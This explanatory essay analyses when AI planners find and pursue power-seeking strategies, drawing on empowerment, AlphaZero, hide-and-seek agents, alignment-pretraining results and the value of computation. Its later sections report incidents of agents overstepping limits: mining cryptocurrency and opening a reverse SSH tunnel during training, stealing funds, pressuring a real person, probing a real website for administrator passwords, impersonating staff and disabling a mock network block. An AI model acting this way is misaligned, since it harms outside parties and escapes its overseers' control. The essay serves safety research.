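*Empowerment* is a more general way to score a position by its options. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 as the *channel capacity* between a sequence of *n* actions and the resulting state. In communication theory, channel capacity measures how much information can get from a sender to a receiver. Here the actions are the message, and the agent has high empowerment if different actions reliably lead to different results.

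If each action always has the same result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On a three-by-three grid where the agent can move or stay, it can reach three cells in one step from a corner and five from the centre, so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits in the corner and 2.3 bits in the centre. If it looks two steps ahead, the figures are 2.6 and 3.2 bits. An agent that has shut down can reach only one state, so its empowerment is zero.

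The score doesn't depend on a goal, so a planner can use it for any task. It also doesn't predict what the agent will do next. The introduction *Empowerment* (2013) distinguishes the pattern of actions that achieves the highest capacity, which is used to measure a position, from the actions an agent takes when it seeks empowerment and chooses which position to go to.

Empowerment is easy to compute on a small grid but not in general. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute" and notes that people usually have to approximate it, for example with neural networks. The number of action sequences also grows exponentially with *n*. A planner with limited compute can count its next moves, but accurately measuring what it could do in twenty steps might take as much compute as the search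 this was meant to avoid.

Empowerment over a few steps can also be misleading. Turner and colleagues show that in some environments the score changes depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. In others, two positions get the same score although one offers much more control along the way, because empowerment counts only where the agent ends up. These errors could make a planner miss a powerful position as easily as overrate one.

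### Subgoals that many goals share

The short-sighted planner discussed so far has to be told that options are valuable. It may also come to favour certain states because they reduce the computation needed for planning. If many goals share a subgoal, the planner has to find a route to it only once.

Suppose a planner expects to work on 100 goals, each ten steps away, with three possible actions at each step. Searching for each goal separately means checking 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences per goal, or about 5.9 million in total. If all the routes pass through the same hub after five steps, the planner can check 3⁵, or 243, sequences once to find the hub, then another 243 from there for each goal. The total falls to 24,543, a reduction of more than 99%.

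Some writers on AI safety argue that planning for a wide range of goals is computationally feasible only because so many goals have subgoals in common. The instrumental convergence thesis is also about states that are useful for many goals. If the argument is right, a planner with little compute has a particular reason to learn where those states are and to go there first. Turner and colleagues cite a similar method from 2002, which looks for bottlenecks (states that connect one part of an environment to another) and steers the agent towards them.

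Shared subgoals don't have to be a form of power. Reading the error message, for example, helps with almost any programming task and gives the agent nothing it wasn't supposed to have. The argument shows that a limited planner will favour generally useful steps. Some of those steps, such as getting more machine time, can go beyond what its principals have granted.

### Which options count?

Short lookahead may not strengthen the pull towards power, because a planner that keeps its options open may value only nearby options that it is allowed to use. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues expect an agent moving through a room not to break a vase, because it couldn't undo that and would lose options. Saving a backup before editing code keeps options open in the same way. These actions increase or protect POWER, but they stay within what the agent has been granted, so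 they aren't power-seeking strategies.

Turner and colleagues also show that a limited agent's sense of its own power depends on what it knows. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that someone has the power to win the lottery. In their example, going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three. Two of the three states on the right can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomical number, so the agent almost certainly never finds them.

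With random rewards between 0 and 1, a planner that knows everything values the right side at 3/4 and the left side at 2/3. The limited agent knows only one of the final states on the right, so it values the right side at 1/2. It goes left, towards the options it knows how to use. If going right stands for breaking into a system, an agent that doesn't know what it could do there has no reason to break in, however much it values options.

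Designers can also influence which parts of the future an agent tries to control. In the version of empowerment in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a *sensor* selects these parts, and the rest of the future state doesn't affect the agent's score. A designer could exclude other people's resources from the sensor. Controlling those resources would then not directly raise the agent's score, though the agent might still seek them as a way to control what the sensor includes.

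But local options can be harmful. Suppose the midnight agent would have five useful commands available after one step into the code and twelve after one step into the scheduler. If it gets half a point for each command, it scores the scheduler at 6 and the code at 2.5, so it would prefer the scheduler even when it had plenty of time. If the engineer has approved only three of the scheduler's commands and the agent counts only approved ones, the scheduler's score falls to 1.5 and the agent starts with the code.

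The engineer can make that correction if she wrote the scoring rule herself. If the agent learned its preference for options during training, the preference will reflect whatever options helped it there, whether or not they were permitted.

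## How do learned heuristics lower the cost?

Training can give a planner a preference for options, and it can also store the results of many searches, so that the planner later starts near a good plan and doesn't have to look for it again. Researchers call this *amortisation*, after the accounting practice of spreading a large expense over many years.

Suppose the midnight agent practises on 1,000 simulated evenings before its first real job. It tries all 27 plans on each one, and its developers reward only an early finish. If SSL finishes first every time, training raises the probabilities of its three steps until the agent proposes SSL straight away. The agent examines 27,000 candidates during training. On every real evening it then examines one candidate instead of 27, so it takes 1,039 evenings, or almost three years, to save more candidates than it examined during training. If the developers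 run 1,000 copies, the copies together reach that point on the second evening.

A search budget of one candidate is now enough to find SSL, because the developers have already paid for the search.

### Fewer positions, stronger play

Board games are a good place to measure the savings, since researchers can count every position a program examines. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the program turns searches into a policy:

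1. A neural network takes a position as input. It gives each possible move *a* a probability *p*ₐ and produces an estimate *v* of how the game will end.
2. A search plays out simulated games from that position. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions and have had few visits so far.
3. The program picks its move according to πₐ, the share of the search's visits that went to each move.
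4. The game ends with a result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ πₐ log *p*ₐ. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's internal numbers small.)

The squared part shrinks as the network's estimates get closer to the real results, and the sum pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's. If the network gives three moves a probability of one third each, and the search spends 80% of its visits on one of them, training moves the network's probability for that move towards 80%. The next search from a similar position then starts roughly where this one finished.

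In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, a champion engine of the older type. Both had one minute per move in their match, so AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions per move and Stockfish about 4.2 billion. Despite examining almost 900 times fewer positions, AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72.

These figures are counts of positions, not measures of compute. AlphaZero ran on four chips designed for neural networks and did much more work on each position. Stockfish also used heuristics, including handwritten rules for judging positions and for skipping moves that looked poor, so the match compares learned heuristics with handwritten ones. Training AlphaZero also took a lot of compute. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate practice games, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of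 training. If those chips were comparable to the four in the match, the four hours used as much chip time as 300,000 one-minute moves.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search such training replaces. He trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He took snapshots of the programs at different stages of training on a 9×9 board and varied how many positions they searched per move, from 1 to 512. Programs given ten times more training compute played equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. With a hundred times more training compute, they would need about 1/225 as much. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

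Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because he had expected search during play to take much less compute. Search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Training is therefore a poor use of compute for a program that makes only one move, but probably a very good one for a model that millions of people use.

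Even with learned heuristics, the compute required still grows exponentially. Each time Jones enlarged the board by one row and one column, perfect play took seven times as much training compute. A 9×9 board therefore took about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess program that plays without searching. They had Stockfish search each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games for 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to make one after another. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimates.

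When the model plays, it makes one prediction for each legal move, usually about 30, and picks the move with the highest prediction. It doesn't work through the opponent's replies. On the chess site Lichess, the largest model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counts only if the whole sequence of moves is right. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the model can't just have memorised them.

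Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero with its search switched off:

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, position estimates only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Largest model of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
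| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero playing from its move probabilities alone would score about 2% against the same program with 400 simulations per move, by the usual rating formula. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained comes closer to Stockfish, but they conclude that a perfect copy is not yet achievable. The strongest chess programs combine learned networks with search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that even Stockfish, long known for its handwritten rules, now uses a neural network to help judge positions.

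A small search budget is weak evidence that a planner will miss a complicated plan. A chess puzzle can require several precise moves in a row, and Ruoss and colleagues trained a model that found nearly all of these moves without searching beyond the next one. To do this, the model needed billions of training examples of good and bad moves.

### Locking away the ramps

Chess has little that resembles power-seeking, but a hide-and-seek game from OpenAI comes closer. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play it in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders tried to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place so that the other team couldn't move them. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96.

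The hiders earned a point when all of them were hidden and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' score was the reverse. Apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, there was no other reward. Nothing in the score encouraged the agents to touch a box or a ramp, but strategies for using them appeared one after another:

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
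|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock every unused box before they build | Later still |

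The hiders lock up ramps and spare boxes to keep them from the seekers, though they gain nothing directly from doing so. They are hoarding resources as a means to something else, but this isn't power-seeking in the sense used here, since the game allows it.

Finding the strategies took enormous amounts of practice, but using them is cheap. At each time step, an agent runs a small network of 1.6 million parameters once and draws an action from the resulting probabilities. It doesn't build a tree of possible futures. Before the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, the agents had played about 26 billion time steps. Afterwards, the hiders could do it within the 96 steps they had to prepare. (Those 26 billion steps also taught them everything else about the game.)

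Competition made the discoveries easier because each new strategy was a fairly small change from what the agents already did. For example, once the seekers could climb into forts, a hider that happened to move a ramp out of reach did better. Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to be the last stage and were surprised when the seekers started riding boxes. This worked because the simulation let agents move themselves while standing on a box they were holding.

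Even so, none of these discoveries was certain. The default set-up processed 64,000 short stretches of play per update and reached the ramp-locking stage in 34 hours. Versions that processed 16,000 or fewer never reached that stage. The agents also found fewer strategies when the researchers varied the game's layout less.

### Plans that people have already written down

A language model may not need millions of games to learn a strategy that somebody has already described. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. These include advice on getting more computing time, reports of break-ins, and many stories about machines that resist being switched off.

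Descriptions in training data can affect what a model does as well as what it knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a model that learned facts about a made-up AI assistant and could then act like that assistant, although its training included no examples of the assistant at work. It also cites a finding that training on documents about *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, leads models to reward hack. Text predicting that AI will misbehave could therefore contribute to misbehavior in models trained on it.

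In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most material about AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

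The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions. One was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The invented documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
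| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The added stories of bad behaviour also made no difference in situations they didn't cover. The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations and lasted through further training to make the models helpful and safe. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%.

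However, every question included the power-seeking option, so the experiment measures only which option a model chooses. The stories of good behaviour also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so the best-behaved model had read thousands of extra descriptions of the options it turned down. That model may well find such plans more easily than the ordinary model while being much less likely to choose them.

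Testing how hard power-seeking plans are to find would require giving the same four models an open-ended job and counting how often each one proposed such a plan unprompted. If filtering made these plans rarer, that would be the first direct sign that leaving out text can make them harder to find. The small models in this study probably couldn't do such jobs well enough for the results to mean much.

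### New plans or likelier ones?

After pretraining, developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this produces new strategies or only makes known ones more frequent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems whose answers a computer can check. It measures *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt counts as a candidate in a search, *k* is the search budget.

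The trained models solved more problems than the untrained ones when each model had one attempt per problem, but the untrained models solved more when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Over one training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

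Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. In one set, the untrained model had got the right answer to 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. On two competition problems, they also found that the untrained model already assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that this kind of training makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, and doesn't add fundamentally new ones.

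The number of attempts needed to find a plan often depends only on how likely the model is to propose it. If a model proposes a plan once in 1,000 attempts, finding it takes 1,000 attempts on average. Training that raises the probability to one half reduces the average to two, even though the untrained model would eventually have found the plan too. Training may also make plans that earn no reward rarer, which would explain why the trained models solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. Reinforcement learning could therefore make SSL harder to find if the model is rewarded in training only for work on the code.

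Some of the replies argue that training does create new strategies. A model can improve at each part of a problem separately and then combine the parts. This addresses an objection described in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), that a model that never produces a correct solution never earns a reward, so training has nothing to strengthen. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It gets the whole solution right once in 100,000 attempts, which few experiments would see. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats such solutions as new. Yue and colleagues could answer that the model could already produce them at very low probability, but under either description, a planner with a budget of 1,000 attempts would be unlikely to find one before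 the training.

Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model gave in arithmetic but not its internal representation of errors. Both findings could be right, since they concern different parts of the process.

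It is unclear whether longer training helps models find new strategies. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for unusually long and reports gains of 14.7% in maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't by themselves show new strategies, because scores also rise when a model becomes more likely to use solutions it already knew. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that models can go beyond their starting point if they practise on tasks in a suitable order. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result, and suggested that models might need to act in an environment over many steps to find anything new. Agents now train that way, so their result may not apply to these agents.

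Models can learn new strategies from each other. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems that it couldn't solve before the training, even with the most attempts they allowed. One compute-intensive search can therefore supply a strategy to many models that use less compute.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

ROME is an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that does software tasks by writing code and running commands. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the team that built it, reports that during reinforcement learning in 2025, ROME began using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that earn digital coins.

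Alibaba's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

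In one case, the agent opened a *reverse SSH tunnel* to a computer outside Alibaba. The connection starts from the inside and lets the outside computer back in, so it gets around a firewall that blocks only incoming connections. In other cases, the agent mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its training. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

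Opening a reverse tunnel takes a single command, and mining cryptocurrency takes a few steps that are widely documented online. A language model trained on web text and large amounts of code has probably seen both many times, so it could propose them without much search. Even a very unlikely proposal will turn up given enough runs. ROME's training used more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, and an action with a one in 100,000 chance per attempt would happen about ten times in a million attempts.

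That might explain how the agent found these actions, but not why it took them. The team calls them "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which suggests that they served some goal, but the team doesn't identify one. It also doesn't report how many episodes included mining, whether those episodes earned more reward than others, who controlled the outside computer or where any coins went. If mining earned no reward, it isn't obvious why reinforcement learning would make it more common.

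Another possible explanation is that an agent ran a malicious file that started the miner. The team built its training tasks partly from more than 20,000 public code repositories, any of which could have contained such a file. The team says the agent started the relevant steps, which counts against this explanation, but it doesn't publish the logs or the commands, so outsiders can't check.

The team's account doesn't establish that ROME found these strategies in pursuit of its training objective, although ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) reports that it did. The link between means and goal is much clearer in a later case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, an OpenAI agent in a test needed to pay a transaction fee, so it wrote a script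 to find accounts whose secret recovery phrases were public and took the money from one of them.

ROME is therefore good evidence that an agent can take unauthorised resources without being told to, if the team read its logs correctly. It is much weaker evidence that the agent took them as a means to an end, and the mining may not be power-seeking in the sense used here.

### Where practice runs out

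A learned heuristic helps most with tasks that resemble its training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve equations made of strings of characters. The model learned to derive the answer on familiar kinds of equation. On unfamiliar kinds, it went back to trying candidates one after another, which didn't work well and took nearly as much compute as blind search.

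The hide-and-seek agents had similar trouble with new tasks. Baker and colleagues tested them on memory, navigation and building, and on several of these tests they learned faster or did better than agents trained from scratch. But the differences were modest, and the researchers thought the skills learned in hide-and-seek were too tangled together to reuse easily.

A single gap of this kind can make the search much longer. In the 30-step plan described earlier, one unfamiliar step multiplied the bound on the search by 900. Training on a wider range of tasks can close such gaps. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, adding a related type of equation to the training restored the better method on the unfamiliar equations. So a plan that is hard to find with today's policy may become easy to find after the next round of training, even if no one intended that.

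A lasting takeover is a much harder case for a learned heuristic because there are no examples to learn from. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, each with exact rules and a clear result. Developers can't train a model on takeovers this way because they have no reliable simulator of how governments and companies would respond. Novels and essays describe many takeover plans, but no one has tested whether they would work. A model can recall the general idea from them with almost no search and still have little evidence for comparing versions of a plan.

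Many of the individual steps do have examples. Agents learn to copy files, rent servers and manage accounts in ordinary work, and to break into other people's machines in security exercises. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that practice on separate parts can make a whole solution likely. If that is right, the same might be true of a longer scheme made of familiar parts.

Data is scarcest for the parts of a power-seeking strategy where people fight back. The seekers in hide-and-seek needed about 270 million more games to get around the locked ramps, and they could try again after each failure. An AI system that attempted a takeover would get very few tries, and its opponents would change their defences after each one.

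## When does a planner look beyond the ordinary way of doing its task?

A planner that already has a good plan may have no reason to look for another. Suppose the midnight agent has found CCL, the ordinary route, and expects the rewritten simulation to finish at half past eleven. It might find SSL after considering only a few more candidates, but it would gain very little, because the results will probably be ready on time anyway. If the code can't be sped up, SSL is no easier to find, but the agent has a much better reason to keep looking.

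### What is another block of search worth?

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way to measure this reason. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits them with defining the *value of computation* in 1991. It is the improvement a planner can expect in its decision from computing more, minus a penalty for the extra computation. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell describes a method that always does the most valuable computation next and stops when the value of continuing is negative. The planner then takes the best action it has found.

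In a made-up example, success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the next block of search subtracts 0.001 from the planner's payoff. The planner would then accept a 0.1 percentage point lower chance of success to avoid that search. The block has a 1% chance of turning up a power-seeking strategy that succeeds with probability 0.99.

If the ordinary plan succeeds with probability 0.95, finding the strategy would raise that by 0.04. The expected gain from the search is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, which is less than the penalty for searching, so the planner stops. If the ordinary plan can't succeed, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, almost ten times the penalty, and the planner continues.

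| Ordinary plan's chance of success | Expected gain from the next block | Gain minus cost | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0004 | −0.0006 | Stops |
| 0.89 | 0.0010 | 0 | Either |
| 0.50 | 0.0049 | +0.0039 | Continues |
| 0 | 0.0099 | +0.0089 | Continues |

The planner with the 95% plan stops, but not by a wide margin. It would continue if the penalty for a block were less than 0.0004, or if training raised the chance of finding the strategy from 1% to 3%.

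This planner scores plans only by their chance of success. Suppose it also subtracts 0.05 for taking other people's machines. The power-seeking strategy then scores 0.94, which is less than the ordinary plan, so the planner wouldn't look for it even if searching took no compute. But if the ordinary plan can't succeed, the same penalty lowers the expected gain from searching only from 0.0099 to 0.0094. The penalty would have to be more than 0.89 to make the planner stop searching. A small penalty for breaking rules could therefore look like a firm principle as long as the agent's tasks were going well.

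A planner usually can't choose to search only for power-seeking strategies, or only for ordinary ones. If the same block also had a 10% chance of finding a better ordinary plan, one that works 99% of the time, that chance alone would add 0.004, enough to justify running the block. The planner would then continue searching for a better ordinary plan and might find SSL along the way.

The decision to search further also depends on whether the planner values each block separately. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* notes that researchers have typically assumed a greedy planner, which judges computation one step at a time, to keep the mathematics manageable. Suppose the first block only reveals that the scheduler exists, and a second block then has a 10% chance of finding SSL. The first block changes no decision by itself, so a greedy planner with the 95% plan doesn't search it.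 Searching both blocks adds 0.004 to the expected value before subtracting 0.002 for computation, so a planner that considers them together will continue.

### The single paperclip

The classic argument against expecting a planner to stop comes from Bostrom, who imagined an agent that has to make only a few paperclips, or in the simplest case just one. After making it, the agent still can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors may be faulty or the paperclip may not meet the specification. It can use more resources to check the paperclip, and then more to check the equipment that did the checking. If its only goal is to maximize its chance of success, it can always use more resources to raise that chance slightly, even though it has no use for a second paperclip.

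The argument applies to an agent that can search and check without using any resources. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure it will succeed in making its paperclip, and each check lets it find and fix nine tenths of the remaining possible errors. The first check adds 0.0009 to its chance of success, the second adds 0.00009, and each later check adds a tenth as much as the one before. If checks use no resources, the agent never stops, but if each check uses resources worth even a millionth of the value of success, it stops after three, because the fourth would add only 0.0000009.

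So a small penalty for computation is enough to stop the agent from searching further, but the penalty has to count in the agent's own score. Developers pay for the electricity and chips, and an agent whose score ignores those bills has no reason to save compute. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) analyses both a planner that is penalised for each computation and one with a fixed budget. A planner with a fixed budget and no penalty loses nothing by using the whole budget. It can safely stop early if it has an action that no other could beat, whatever the facts turn out to be, but a plan with a 95% chance of success rarely meets that condition.

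The midnight agent's deadline penalizes search only after the first half hour. CCL would finish thirty minutes early, so the agent can spend that time looking for something better. At one candidate per second, it can consider 1,800 candidates. Any further search before it starts on the code makes it late.

A second answer to Bostrom is to use a stopping rule based on *satisficing*, a word the economist Herbert Simon coined in the 1950s. The planner sets a standard in advance and takes the first plan that meets it. If the standard is a 95% chance of success, the planner accepts CCL and stops, however much compute is available. The agent with the paperclip would also stop immediately, since it is already 99.9% sure.

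Satisficing has its own weaknesses. A planner that starts with the scheduler reaches SSL before CCL, so it accepts SSL as good enough. A planner that requires a 97% success rate would reject a CCL that works 95% of the time and keep searching. If no ordinary plan can succeed, satisficing gives the planner no reason to stop until it finds a plan that meets the standard, and that plan may be power-seeking. A penalty on search at least makes a planner give up when success becomes unlikely enough.

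### When the first attempt fails

Planners can't follow any of these rules perfectly, because working out whether to search further also takes computing. A planner needs to reason about when to stop reasoning, then about when to stop that reasoning, and so on, which *Defeasible Decisions* calls "Hamlet's problem". Its solution is to accept a decision that may not be the best possible. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that perfect reasoning about what to compute can be worse than none, because a good planner may reach the same solution without it and use less compute. Some imperfect reasoning about what to compute can still be better than perfect reasoning or none.

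One way around the problem is to do part of the work in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a method, published by Russell and Wefald in 1989, that prepares a system to estimate quickly how a computation would affect its intended action. Training may have a similar effect on a language model by giving it a habit of stopping or persisting. If nearly all its training tasks have a solution, and giving up never earns a reward, it could well learn to persist longer than the value of computation justifies.

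In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), after its first efforts failed, the model unexpectedly used fake identities to pressure a real person who maintained software outside the test. Anthropic said that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model continued even after it learned that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. A planner that followed the value of computation would have lowered its estimate of the plan's value at that point and probably stopped.

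The ordinary way also failed in the o1-preview case, where a bug kept the target program from starting. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions that make unintended hacking more likely, including a difficult or impossible task and grading that looks only at the final answer. The article's lessons come from the break-in at Hugging Face, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines in detail.

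These cases are consistent with the idea that agents look for other methods when the ordinary one fails. They can't establish it, because people write about runs in which an agent did something alarming and seldom about runs in which it got stuck and said so.

### Problems that don't exist

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, deliberately made the ordinary way of doing a task impossible. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the company wanted to know whether agents running on Google's model Gemini 4 Argon would then take unauthorised actions, even with the model's built-in protections switched on.

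The agents had to retrieve the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. The problems they had to look up did not exist. They were also told repeatedly never to stop or give up, but nobody told them to break into a website or pose as someone else.

On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and records of past evaluations. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives figures of ten problems and 80 agents, which may cover more than that one day.) Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests at an address it had set up for the purpose, and 487 messages, some in the names of its own employees. If all 40 agents took part equally,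 each made about 900 requests, or five per minute.

Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site. On 23 October, some of the agents worked out that they were on a copy and found their way back to the real site. They also got around further restrictions that Trajectory Labs added. From 26 October, Epoch AI took part in more experiments, this time knowing that the agents would have internet access, and received over 65,000 further requests.

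Trajectory Labs also ran agents in environments that had no network connection but contained a mock control that appeared to block network access. The agents tried to disable the control and succeeded in all three complete runs. Such behaviour is therefore unlikely to be rare under these conditions, but three runs are too few to estimate its rate precisely. An agent that disabled the control in only 37% of runs would still do so in three out of three about 5% of the time.

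Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. TecnoAndroid notes that Epoch AI has not independently verified which models were involved, so the claim that they were Gemini models comes from Trajectory Labs alone. Trajectory Labs admitted that it had run experiments without the consent of the organisation they affected and had relied on the model's built-in protections without enough monitoring of its own. On 2 November it suspended all its tests of misaligned behaviour until it had assessed the risks and added safeguards. It now recommends strict isolation for such tests even when they have nothing to do with cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

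Looking for administrators' passwords to get test answers is power-seeking in the sense used here, because the agents sought access they hadn't been given as a means to finish a task. The experiment also resembles the bottom row of the table, where the ordinary plan can't succeed, except that breaking into the real site couldn't have produced the answers either. The agents presumably didn't know that, at least at first.

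Each time a planner searches for a workable power-seeking strategy and fails, it should think it less likely that one exists. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that one exists, and that each block of search has a 2% chance of finding it if it does. The first block then has a 1% chance of success, as in the earlier example. If each block still lowers the planner's utility by 0.001 and the ordinary plan is hopeless, the planner gives up after 146 failures, when it thinks there is only about a 5% chance that the strategy exists.

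If a planner takes an instruction never to stop literally, it can't give up, even when it has evidence that the search is hopeless. The agents' persistence is therefore weak evidence about how they would judge whether searching was worth the effort if they were free to stop.

### The missing comparison

Trajectory Labs' agents faced both an impossible task and an order to persist. To find out whether these conditions caused the behaviour, a researcher would need a control group with a task that agents can do and no order to persist. For example, agents with the same model, tools and time limit could be asked to retrieve the answers to ten real problems from a page they are allowed to read.

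If the control agents collected the answers and stopped, that would support the idea that a planner stops searching once it has a good ordinary plan. If they went looking for administrators' passwords anyway, a workable ordinary route would offer much less protection than we would expect from the value of computation. The press accounts in TecnoAndroid, Punto Informatico and Tom's Hardware mention no control group, though Trajectory Labs may have run one that went unreported.

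Even this control would leave open which of the two conditions mattered, because it changes both at once. Separating them takes four groups:

| | No order to persist | Told never to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Task the agents can do** | How often do agents go beyond the ordinary route when it works? | Does the order have an effect when the ordinary route works? |
| **Impossible task** | Does failure alone lead agents to unauthorised plans? | Trajectory Labs' experiment |

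There is some reason to think the wording matters. Google DeepMind has tested Gemini models for sabotage using an AI investigator that changes details of a scenario to see what causes it. According to a reader's comment on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about these tests, removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" reduced sabotage. An order never to give up could easily have a larger effect than a description of the agent.

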